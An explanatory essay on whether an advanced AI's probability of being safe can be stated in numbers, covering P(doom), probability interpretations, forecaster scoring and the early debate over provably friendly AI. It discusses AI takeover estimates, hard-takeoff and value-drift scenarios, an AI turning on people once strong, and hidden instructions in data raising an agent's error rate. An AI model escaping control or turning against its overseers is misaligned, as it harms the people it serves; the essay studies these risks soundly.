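# Whether the probability that an advanced AI will be safe can be stated in numbers

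## What a probability of safety would measure

Researchers, company executives and policymakers often express the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a probability. The best-known form is "P(doom)", a person's own probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People also state the probability of safety, as in "this AI is safe with probability 95%". They have tried to support such numbers by proof, calculation, testing, written argument and polls of forecasters. These attempts go back to an early debate over whether anyone could prove an AI "friendly", meaning that it acts for the benefit of humans. Others hold that nobody can derive such a number, because what an AI does depends on the people and surroundings it meets.

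The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at a summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to make one. Developers can also be vague about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities, and 0% on whether it states it as severity times probability.

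In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) grant that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has grounds for that figure. They think a government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models owes an explanation of its figures to the people the restriction burdens. Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for unique events, partly because they let others hold a forecaster to account. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody could check compliance with a legal limit on the probability of catastrophe; otherwise, a government that disregards such estimates ignores useful information.

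### What the number has to name

The statement that an AI is "safe with probability 95%" can be true or false only if the speaker specifies the system, the harm, the period, the deployment conditions (the users, tools, other systems and surroundings involved in its use) and any assumptions about human precautions.

What counts as the harm alone causes a good deal of confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the scenarios counted as "doom" vary but generally include extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish these three. Extinction means that every human has died. After an irreversible collapse, people may still be alive but lack the means to restore a viable civilisation. Permanently disempowered people might even be prosperous, but they would have lost any real influence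 over where civilisation goes. Sienicki and Sienicki want every catastrophe probability to be stated with its event, deployment context, period, evidence and assumptions, but they offer no number of their own.

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the guesses of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once ran a team at OpenAI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from smarter systems that those systems later build. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. The two figures measure different outcomes and overlap in only 11 percentage points, the cases where a takeover kills most people within the ten years. The other 9 points of the 20 come from deaths by other causes, such as a more destructive war.

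As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that an AI agent tidies customer databases, and that on average it issues a command to delete records it should keep once in 100,000 tasks. Let "safe" mean that no such deletion goes through in a year. If a clerk reviews the commands and stops nine in ten of the bad ones, the chance of a wrongful deletion per task falls to one in a million.

| Deployment | Tasks in the year | Chance of a bad deletion per task | Probability of a safe year |
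|---|---|---|---|
| One office, with the clerk | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| One office, no clerk | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% |
| A hundred offices, no clerk | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 37% |

The last column is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per task and *n* is the number of tasks. The agent is the same in every row. A claim of "95% safe" would be correct for a deployment of about 5,100 tasks without a clerk, but not for any of the three deployments in the table.

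Even this calculation assumes that the error rate stays fixed and that tasks fail independently of one another. Whether those assumptions hold depends on the agent's surroundings. A customer who hides instructions in a record could raise the error rate, and a hundred copies of one agent that all receive the same odd file may all fail in the same week. For a related reason, Jackson and colleagues assess AI systems, including their tools, interfaces and "scaffolding" (the software that turns a model's outputs into actions), rather than the model alone.

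It is harder to specify what precautions people will take with a powerful future AI than with a clerk in an office, because a frightening estimate may itself lead them to take more. A probability of catastrophe that assumes no further precautions can be several times higher than one that assumes people react as they usually do. Two forecasters who don't state which assumption they are making may give different probabilities without actually disagreeing.

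### Frequency, model output and credence

Even after the speaker has specified all of this, 95% can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the many interpretations philosophers have proposed. For AI safety, the useful distinction is among a long-run frequency, the output of a model, and a credence (a person's degree of belief).

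On the frequency view, a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens. If the database agent has done a million tasks and made ten bad deletions, "one in 100,000" is correct, and anyone with the logs can confirm it. But an event that can happen only once has a frequency of either 0 or 1. This is true of heads on a single coin toss, however biased the coin, and it would be true of a safe outcome when the first AI more capable than its makers arrives. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the frequency view, accepted this and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, "this AI is safe with probability 95%" would be meaningless rather than false.

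People usually estimate the probability of a single case by placing it in a reference class, a set of past cases, and taking the frequency from that set. But every case belongs to many classes, which can give different frequencies. In the encyclopedia's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of class might change a car insurance estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but they find that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes that the worst catastrophes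 in general have never happened, so there are no past events to count.

The objection that no frequency exists is strong for extinction but weak for lesser harms, such as AI systems deleting files or leaking data, because records of those incidents accumulate.

A probability can also be a number calculated from stated premises using a model. It can be correct in the limited sense that the arithmetic follows, or in the fuller sense that the premises are also true. Neither requires the event to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AI estimates, accept this kind of reasoning for asteroids. Asteroid estimates combine parts that people have tested separately. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size grows, so they can extrapolate to impacts that no one has ever seen.

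The parts of such a probability are harder to establish for AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers can specify in advance how things fail in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours quantitative models but acknowledges that they are only as reliable as their assumptions. The model itself may also be wrong, which is called model uncertainty. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can calculate that chance for itself, so anyone who allows for it has to estimate it by judgement.

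A credence can apply to a single event. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician, defined a person's credence in an event as the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs. Someone 95% confident that an AI is safe regards 95 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. The definition is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. The standard solution is to ask what price the person thinks is fair, whether or not she bets.

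Betting prices can reveal incoherent credences. Suppose someone puts safety at 95% and harm at 10%. She would pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the AI is safe and 10 cents for one that returns a dollar if it causes harm. The pair costs her $1.05 and returns exactly $1.00 in every case, so she is certain to lose five cents. But coherence is a weak requirement. Putting safety at 5% and harm at 95% is as coherent as the reverse. The encyclopedia observes that a subjectivism with no further requirements lacks "an analogue of truth".

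The outcome would not show whether a stated probability of safety was right. If someone gives a 95% chance that an AI will be safe and it causes harm, she may have been badly wrong, or the 5% chance may have come up. Her estimate has to be judged by her reasons and her record on other questions. P(doom) figures are credences, or degrees of belief, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for arriving at one.

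### Scoring a forecaster

Checking a forecaster's record starts with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave the US Weather Bureau a score that also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. The version now common, explained in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, codes an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

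Brier's own version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. A set of ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but she would have had a worse score, 0.42, because she never distinguished one occasion from another.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating her confidence worsens her expected score.

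Suppose two forecasters judge whether an AI will be safe over some period. Anna says 95% and Ben says 60%. If the AI is safe, Anna scores 0.0025 and Ben 0.16, so Anna wins. If it does harm, Anna scores 0.9025 and Ben 0.36, so Ben wins. If the true chance of safety was 60%, Ben had it exactly right, but Anna still had a 60% chance of winning. We therefore couldn't tell from a single case that Ben's judgement was better, but we could over hundreds of comparable cases, because he would average 0.24 and Anna about 0.36.

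Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' records on other questions can stand in for the missing cases. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would change their minds about aliens. A good record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F needs on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score. (The figure is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster more steeply for giving a low probability to something that then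 happens.) F needs so many forecasts because G errs on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time.

The size of those numbers depends partly on the set-up. If G answers a thousand questions about one-in-a-million events, G's answers will imply about ten occurrences, when there will almost certainly be none. A test made up of rare events would quickly reveal G's errors. But it would not show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI catastrophe, and the objection about the aliens still applies there. Hickman's case for accountability is most convincing for questions about AI progress that resolve within a few years.

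### Ranges in place of single numbers

Stating a probability of 75% raises the question of why it is not 75.001%. Imprecise probability avoids this question by representing a belief with a set of probability functions instead of the single function used in the orthodox theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The lowest and highest probabilities held by the members bound the range.

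The classic example, due to Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". If they simply want the best chance of winning, no single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. If the probability of blue is given as a range, both preferences can be explained as a dislike of unknown odds.

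Someone with thin evidence about an AI might similarly say that its chance of being safe lies between 60% and 99%. Both ends of this range are matters of judgement, whereas a count of the red marbles fixes the ends of the range for the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes a 1921 passage in which John Maynard Keynes went further and denied that practical judgement can give every argument a numerical probability.

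### Grades of rigour

Estimates differ in how much of the number someone else could reproduce from the same materials. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. The estimates for AI can be roughly ranked by rigour alone.

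Proof is the strongest basis for a claim of safety. It shows that a property follows from premises, but people can still doubt whether the premises describe the real machine and whether the property is the one they care about. Calculation from a model is the next strongest, and others can check its steps and dispute its inputs. Inference from tests takes a failure rate from trials and applies it to actual use, assuming that use will resemble the trials. An estimate from a model or from tests is rigorous if others can check its derivation and someone has tested its assumptions.

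Structured judgement ranks below these. People break an opinion into explicit steps that others can inspect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one example in which experts follow a set protocol to turn an AI's score on a cybersecurity benchmark into an estimate of real-world risk. Another example sorts likelihoods into coarse bands, because a precise figure would overstate what is known. An unaided guess ranks lowest and gives a number without any steps. It is the clearest case of an informal estimate, which a person states from judgement without a derivation that others could check.

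The order ranks estimates by how well they are supported, but a shrewd guess can still be closer to the truth than a calculation with a false premise. Many estimates also mix the grades. Suppose we estimate from tests that an AI is 99.9% likely to be safe under test conditions, and guess that real use has a 50% chance of resembling the tests. The probability that real use resembles the tests and the AI is safe is then 49.95%, a four-digit figure determined almost entirely by the guess.

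## Whether friendliness can be proved or its probability calculated

Between about 2006 and 2012, a small group of researchers argued on mailing lists and blogs over whether anyone could prove that an advanced AI would be friendly. They were mostly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ben Goertzel, one of his main critics, was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog. The two knew each other well; the institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel for a time held the title of the institute's director of research.

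### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

Yudkowsky used "provably friendly AI" to mean an AI with a proof about what happens inside the computer, not a proof that it will do good in the world. Goertzel (2010) quotes his comment explaining this in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* and the blog posts published alongside it. A processor is highly deterministic, so a mathematician can reason about it exactly. The theorem would state that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal, given its beliefs, and that it keeps this whole property, including the commitment to keep it, whenever it rewrites its own program.

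The main attraction of a proof is that it could cover every later version of an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the first version has the proved property, and any version with the property writes only successors that also have it. Then, by induction, every later version has it, however many times the AI rewrites itself. Tests can't provide the same assurance, because the program they examine will no longer be running after the first rewrite. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky denies that testing is enough to guarantee that an AI has taken on the intended values.

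The same clause makes the theorem hard to prove. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So an AI can't simply prove that whatever its successor proves from the same axioms is true, because that would amount to proving the axioms consistent. Goertzel also worried that a sufficiently complex AI might contain more information than any set of axioms a human could understand, in which case humans could not follow the proofs of many of its properties.

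Even a successful proof of this kind would not guarantee that the AI's actions had good results. An engineer can prove that a thermostat will switch the heater off whenever its sensor reads above 21 degrees, whatever the weather, because the claim concerns only the thermostat's response to its sensor. She can't prove in the same way that the room will stay below 21 degrees, because the sun may shine through the window or the sensor may be faulty. Yudkowsky's theorem resembles the first claim. An AI could satisfy the theorem and still poison a patient it wanted to cure, if it wrongly believed that the poison was medicine.

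Goertzel distinguished "internal" friendliness, the property that Yudkowsky hoped to prove, from "physical" friendliness, which meant good results in the world. He worried less about the difficulty of proving internal friendliness than about how to get from internal to physical friendliness. In his extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. An internally friendly AI would then cause a catastrophe through no fault of its own. One can assume such cases away, but he wanted the assumptions stated.

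Cryptographers have met similar gaps between a theorem and its use. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives the example of Michael Rabin, who proved in 1979 that no one could invert his encryption system without being able to factor a number *n*, which is computationally hard when *n* is large. People therefore called the system "provably secure".

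Rabin's theorem is correct, but it does not protect an owner whose machine will decrypt anything a stranger sends. The system squares a message and keeps the remainder after division by *n*, so decrypting means finding a square root. In a toy case where *n* is 77, an attacker picks 10, squares it and sends the remainder, 23, to the owner's machine. Four numbers below 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67) have squares that leave this remainder. If the machine returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. He has now factored *n* and can read every message. The attack depends on how the owner has set up her machine, which the theorem doesn't cover.

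### The environment in Goertzel's equations

In one of his posts from March 2010, Goertzel wrote the problem of physical friendliness as a pair of equations. The first describes the AI:

S(t+1) = q(S(t), E(t))

S(t) is the complete state of the AI at time *t*, including its program and its memory. E(t) is the state of its environment at the same time, which includes the people who use it. The function *q* takes both states and gives the AI's next state, so it describes how the AI thinks, learns and rewrites itself in response to what it meets. The second equation describes the environment:

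E(t+1) = r(S(t), E(t))

The function *r* also takes both states, but it gives the next state of the environment, which depends partly on what the AI does. Goertzel added that the environment is best treated as stochastic (partly random) and not fully known, so *r* should be read as giving a set of possible next states, each with a probability.

To find the AI's state two steps ahead, we need both S(t+1) and E(t+1), so we need both *q* and *r*. Someone who knew every line of the AI's program would know *q* but not *r*, so she couldn't work out what the AI would become after a year among people.

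Goertzel then defined a goal, G(E(t), …, E(t+s)), which assigns a score to the sequence of environment states from time *t* to time *t+s*, and allowed for constraints, C, on the same sequence. Together, G and C are meant to capture what "beneficial" means. Both depend only on E, so they measure what happens around the AI and not its intentions. Yudkowsky's theorem would concern *q*. It could hold for every possible sequence of environments, as the claim about the thermostat does, without determining the value of G.

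Goertzel noted that no method can solve this problem for every system and every goal. He asked instead whether, for a particular G and C, there is some class of systems for which people could find approximate solutions. One of his ideas was that the AI, besides maximising G within the constraints, should also aim to make it easy to estimate how well it would do so. Such an AI would prefer plans whose results people could forecast. He wanted AI to be "predictably beneficial", by which he meant statistically predictable from what people know at a given time. He was therefore not arguing that probabilities of good behaviour are impossible to give.

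Goertzel also sketched a design, called GOLEM, for an AI that would keep its goals as it improved itself. A separate goal evaluator scores possible futures, a predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to bring each one about, and a fixed supervising program installs the candidate with the best prospects. He conjectured that one could prove such a system would preserve its structure, provided that the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. The proof would not cover either condition. He conceded that it is hard to estimate how well the evaluator would work in the real world, and he thought the hardest problem was to build one that could update its goals sensibly as the world changed.

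In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) used these worries to argue against provable friendliness, citing three obstacles. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, but moral philosophers have failed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the physical environment, it would need a formal model of that environment, which would be hard to build because the world is complex and physics has no complete and consistent theory.

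The third obstacle is less severe than it looks, because a proof doesn't need a model of everything. The engineer with the thermostat could prove that the room stays below 23 degrees if she assumed that the sensor is accurate to within one degree and that sunlight adds at most one more. She can check both assumptions with a thermometer. With a general-purpose AI, the difficulty is listing the features of the world that matter. An AI that can write software, persuade people and spend money can affect G in ways that nobody included in the model.

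Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, raised another objection, which applies even to internal friendliness. He suspected that a highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. The designs simple enough to prove things about, including his own GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to be built. He based his suspicion on neuroscience and his own design work, and had no theorem to support it.

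Goertzel and Pitt had the more modest aim of "biasing the odds" so that new AI systems would be significantly more likely than not to be friendly. Their recommendations included teaching an AI ethics in stages, keeping the early steps of self-improvement slow with close human involvement, and developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They gave no probability of friendliness with or without these measures. Their view that the measures would make friendliness likely is also an informal estimate, though they named causes that others can dispute one at a time.

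### Guarantees about complex systems

Richard Loosemore, another participant in these debates, thought the difficulty began with the machine's own internal workings. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore 2006), a set of mailing-list posts, draws on the study of complex adaptive systems, which consist of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Such systems often show regular large-scale behaviour that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the units.

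Loosemore's example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. These rules fit in a few lines, but they produce "gliders" that move across the grid and "guns" that fire gliders at regular intervals. Loosemore believed that nobody would ever find equations that derive all such patterns from the rules. An AGI that learns from a real environment would be far more complicated. Its designer might build the parts to reason by the laws of probability, but she could not assume that the whole would. He concluded that if AGI systems are complex in this sense, a guarantee of friendliness is impossible and looking for one is a waste of time. He allowed that there might be "other indications of Friendliness", but did not say what they would be.

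The Game of Life supports part of this argument. It can imitate any computer, so no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. But some limits on its behaviour can be proved. Each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no pattern, including those nobody has ever seen, can spread faster than one cell per step. Although most large-scale behaviour is impossible to derive, some useful limits on behaviour may therefore still be provable. For instance, it may be feasible to prove that an AI never sends data outside a certain network, even if nobody can prove that it will be kind.

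Loosemore also said that an AGI built on probability theory might not be complex, though he thought the signs strongly suggested it would be. His impossibility claim therefore depends on a premise for which he had evidence but no proof.

### A proof with a probability attached

Another contributor to the mailing lists, Michael Wilson of the company Bitphase AI, described a compromise he called a hybrid theory. It would use proof to rule out some kinds of behaviour, then calculate the probability that the AI would stay friendly within the behaviour that remained possible, possibly with evidence from experiments. Wilson regarded this as a fallback in case a full proof turned out too hard.

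The proposal resembles ordinary engineering, where a designer might prove that a lift cannot move with its doors open and then estimate how often the cable will fail. But Wilson saw a serious difficulty when the system can rewrite itself, because any substantial uncertainty about one rewrite compounds over the following ones, and a theory that allows for it soon becomes useless. He was answering a message from Matt Mahoney, who had objected that the first AI has to get friendliness right when it programs a more powerful one, and that each later AI has to do the same, without a mistake anywhere in the chain.

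Suppose that each rewrite preserves friendliness with probability 0.999 and that failures are independent. The probability that friendliness survives 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, each rewrite would have to preserve friendliness with a probability of about 0.99999. A proof by induction that every rewrite preserves friendliness avoids this problem because it holds for any number of rewrites. Its premises may still be false, and a hardware fault could occur at any step.

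The result changes a great deal if failures are not independent. Suppose the only danger is a single flaw in the original theory, which has a 0.001 chance of existing and would cause a failure at the first rewrite. An AI that gets through the first rewrite would then get through the rest, so the probability that it is still friendly after 1,000 rewrites is 0.999. The result also changes if each version checks its work better than the one before, so that the chance of an error starts at 0.001 and halves with each rewrite. The chances then add up to less than 0.002, and the AI stays friendly with a probability of about 0.998 however often it rewrites itself. Wilson mentioned that the AI might also correct flaws in the original theory, but it could do so only if it had an accurate description of what the theory was meant to achieve.

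So the same figure for the first rewrite can give an overall probability anywhere from 0.37 to 0.999, depending on how failures at different steps are related. Nobody had observed an AI rewriting itself in this way, so there was no evidence of how they are related. Wilson added that people make serious mistakes when they reason about probabilities, even with formal methods. He preferred provable friendliness, with many layers of redundancy, if anyone could achieve it.

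Kornai (2012), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, reached a similar preference through a different argument. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky's search for mathematical guarantees had met considerable scepticism, but argued that standard safety engineering can determine how much risk from an AGI is acceptable, and that only mathematical proof can keep the risk that low. He also wanted automated theorem proving, so that several people could reasonably check the result. Even if Kornai is right that only a proof would be good enough, that would not show that a proof is possible, and Goertzel's and Loosemore's objections still have to be answered.

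### From "almost sure" to "non-zero risk"

The dispute over proof was also a dispute about how dangerous an unproven AI would be. Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to a belief he attributed to the institute's leaders and community, that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He could not find the argument set out anywhere, so he reconstructed it himself from conversations and online posts. It had four parts:

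- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so rapidly that humans can do little to stop it. (People in the debate called this a "hard takeoff".)
- A hard takeoff that doesn't begin from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI that has no respect for people's right to exist.

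Goertzel found the first part reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed over time and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but couldn't estimate the odds with any confidence. He had no "strong sense of the probability" that an AGI that seemed friendly, but hadn't been proved so, would turn out well after a hard takeoff. He expected researchers to identify the features the outcome would depend on by building and studying early AGI systems. His main complaint was that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely.

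The exchange continued in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser was then the institute's executive director. Goertzel described a guest lecture that Anna Salamon, one of Muehlhauser's co-authors, gave to a class at Rutgers University in 2010. In Goertzel's paraphrase, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was "ALMOST SURE" to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and bring it into society. He said she then fell back on the claim that there was at least a "non-zero risk" and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He reported having much the same conversation with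 several other people from the institute.

Goertzel's reply about random minds is a good one, and it is an instance of the reference class problem. The share of friendly minds could be one in a trillion among all possible minds and nine in ten among minds that people have designed and taught to be friendly. The random-mind argument therefore gives almost no information about the AI that people would actually build, unless there is also a reason to think that design and teaching would fail. The claim about fragile values was meant to provide that reason.

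Someone who believes that disaster is almost certain may argue only that its probability is non-zero, in the hope of finding common ground. This weaker claim may be enough to justify caution, since even a small chance of losing everyone is serious, but it gives listeners no more reason than before to believe that disaster is almost certain. Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition without such an argument. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the arguments, then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing.

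The two men also disagreed about what good reasoning requires. Muehlhauser defended "technical rationality", which draws on logic, probability theory, decision theory and psychological research on how people depart from these standards. Goertzel contrasted this with "semi-formal" rationality, the broader mixture of observation, argument and judgement that he credited with producing science and technology. He pointed out that the mathematical arguments for probability theory make assumptions that real reasoners can't meet. One is roughly that different routes to a conclusion always give the same estimate, which he thought only a mind with unlimited computing power could achieve. Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal that limited minds can approximate, and that science works because it approximates the ideal better than tradition or faith does. Goertzel replied that no theorem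 identifies the best way to reason when computing power is severely limited.

Neither position settles whether an AI will be safe. Someone can use probability theory to combine her estimates and revise them in the light of evidence, but she has to get the estimates of takeoff or value drift from somewhere else. Goertzel recalled Yudkowsky telling him several times that a clear rational argument need not be mathematical. Goertzel agreed, and named a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers as a model. Others had informally presented the idea that machines might soon far exceed human intelligence, and Chalmers argued for it in careful steps. Muehlhauser wished that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written such a paper ten years earlier.

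An argument of this kind is structured judgement. It prevents a speaker from defending "highly likely" with reasons that support only "possible", because readers could see the gap. It doesn't produce a probability by itself.

Bostrom later published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, which Goertzel (2015) reviewed at length in an essay of the same title. In 2010 Goertzel had listed Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. He now credited Bostrom with its most rigorous presentation, but thought the arguments were no stronger than before. Bostrom claims, for example, that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Goertzel asked whether this meant 90 per cent of agents or 0.01 per cent, and answered that nobody knew enough to give even a rough number. He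 also repeated that the AIs people build will not be a random sample, since their makers, users and physical surroundings will all shape them.

### Averaging over unknown conditions

One could extend Goertzel's and Loosemore's objections to argue that nobody can ever derive a probability that an AI will be safe, because what it does depends on people and surroundings that nobody can specify in advance. Goertzel did not go this far, since he hoped for statistical predictions. The argument is still worth testing because, if correct, it would rule out every numerical probability of safety.

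No one can prove that an AI will produce good results in all environments, because one environment in which it causes harm is enough to refute the claim, and it is always possible to imagine one. But a probability of good results can be an average over environments, each weighted by the chance that the AI will meet it. Car insurers do this when they set a premium without knowing which roads a driver will take.

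Suppose that an AI is safe with probability 0.999 when its users are honest and 0.9 when someone is trying to misuse it. If *b* is the chance that someone is trying to misuse it, the overall probability of safety is 0.999(1 − *b*) + 0.9*b*. When *b* is 0.1, this is about 0.989. If all we know is that *b* is between 0 and 0.5, the probability of safety is between 0.9495 and 0.999. Across this narrow-looking range, the chance of harm varies about fiftyfold, from one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

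The calculation is simple but needs a tested figure for *b*. A company that has run similar systems for years could take one from its records, but no such records exist for a new kind of AI. The list of conditions may also be incomplete, and any figure for the chance that the AI meets conditions nobody thought of is a guess. If that chance is up to 10%, and the AI's safety under those conditions could be anything from 0 to 1, the lower end of the range falls to about 0.85, assuming B still makes up at most half of the remainder.

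Weather forecasting shows that people can calculate probabilities for a complex system even when some inputs are unknown. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until they spoil a detailed forecast. Forecasters therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points and count how often it rains. They can then check calibration across thousands of forecasts and correct their methods. Their task is also easier because the weather does not react to the forecast.

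If officials forecast that cases in an epidemic will double, many people stay at home, and cases may not double. An AI's environment can also change in response to the AI. Attackers look for the conditions under which it fails, and users who have seen it work well for months may stop checking its output. In Goertzel's notation, E(t+1) depends on S(t), so the AI helps to determine which inputs it receives later. An estimate of *b* from the first month of use may be wrong by the sixth. If attackers can bring about conditions B whenever they like, the relevant figure for their sessions is 0.9, however rare B was before.

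A forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the forecaster knows how strong the reaction will be. Suppose the risk of a certain AI accident is 20% without extra precautions, and each percentage point in the published estimate prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point. A published estimate of 20% would be wrong, because the risk would fall to 10%. An estimate of 13.3% would be correct, because the risk would fall to 13.3%. Epidemic forecasters can try to learn the strength of such reactions from earlier outbreaks, but there have been no earlier cases of an AI more capable than its makers.

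The argument from inputs therefore shows only that deriving a probability of safety requires a tested account of the conditions of use and of how they respond to the AI, and that nobody has one for the most advanced systems. This is weaker than the intended conclusion, that such a probability is impossible in principle.

This weaker conclusion applies to optimists as much as to pessimists. Goertzel and Pitt mention Hugo de Garis, who thought it extremely unlikely that a vastly superhuman mind would care about human benefit, and Mark Waser, who thought friendliness essentially inevitable because he believed greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation. Both made confident claims about how such minds would behave among people without a tested model of that behaviour. Ignorance doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely either, since a person who knows nothing about *b* has no better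 grounds for 50% than for 5% or 95%.

Some critics of confident predictions of doom have made confident claims themselves. In a later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore examined scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly nevertheless does people terrible harm. He found the AIs logically incoherent and dismissed the scenarios as "extremely implausible". He also suggested that such an AI would most likely notice the incoherence and change itself to become more stable and "(probably) safer". An argument that a design is incoherent can be a good reason to reject a scenario that depends on it. But his earlier argument from complex systems gave reason to distrust predictions of large-scale behaviour, such as how an AI would rewrite itself.

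Goertzel was more careful, though not entirely even-handed. He correctly said that uncertainty about frightening outcomes does not justify assigning them a high probability, but it does not justify a low one either. He saw no reason to expect an AI that behaves well while it is weak to turn on people once it is strong, but the lack of a reason to expect this is not evidence that it is rare. More constructively, he suggested using simulations and experiments on less capable AIs to find out under what conditions such a turn occurs.

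### Safety as a property of whole systems

Another version of the argument from inputs doesn't depend on ignorance. Safety engineers often treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and procedures, and not of its individual parts. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for the probability that an AI model is safe, even if we know everything about the model, because only the system in which people use it can be safe or unsafe.

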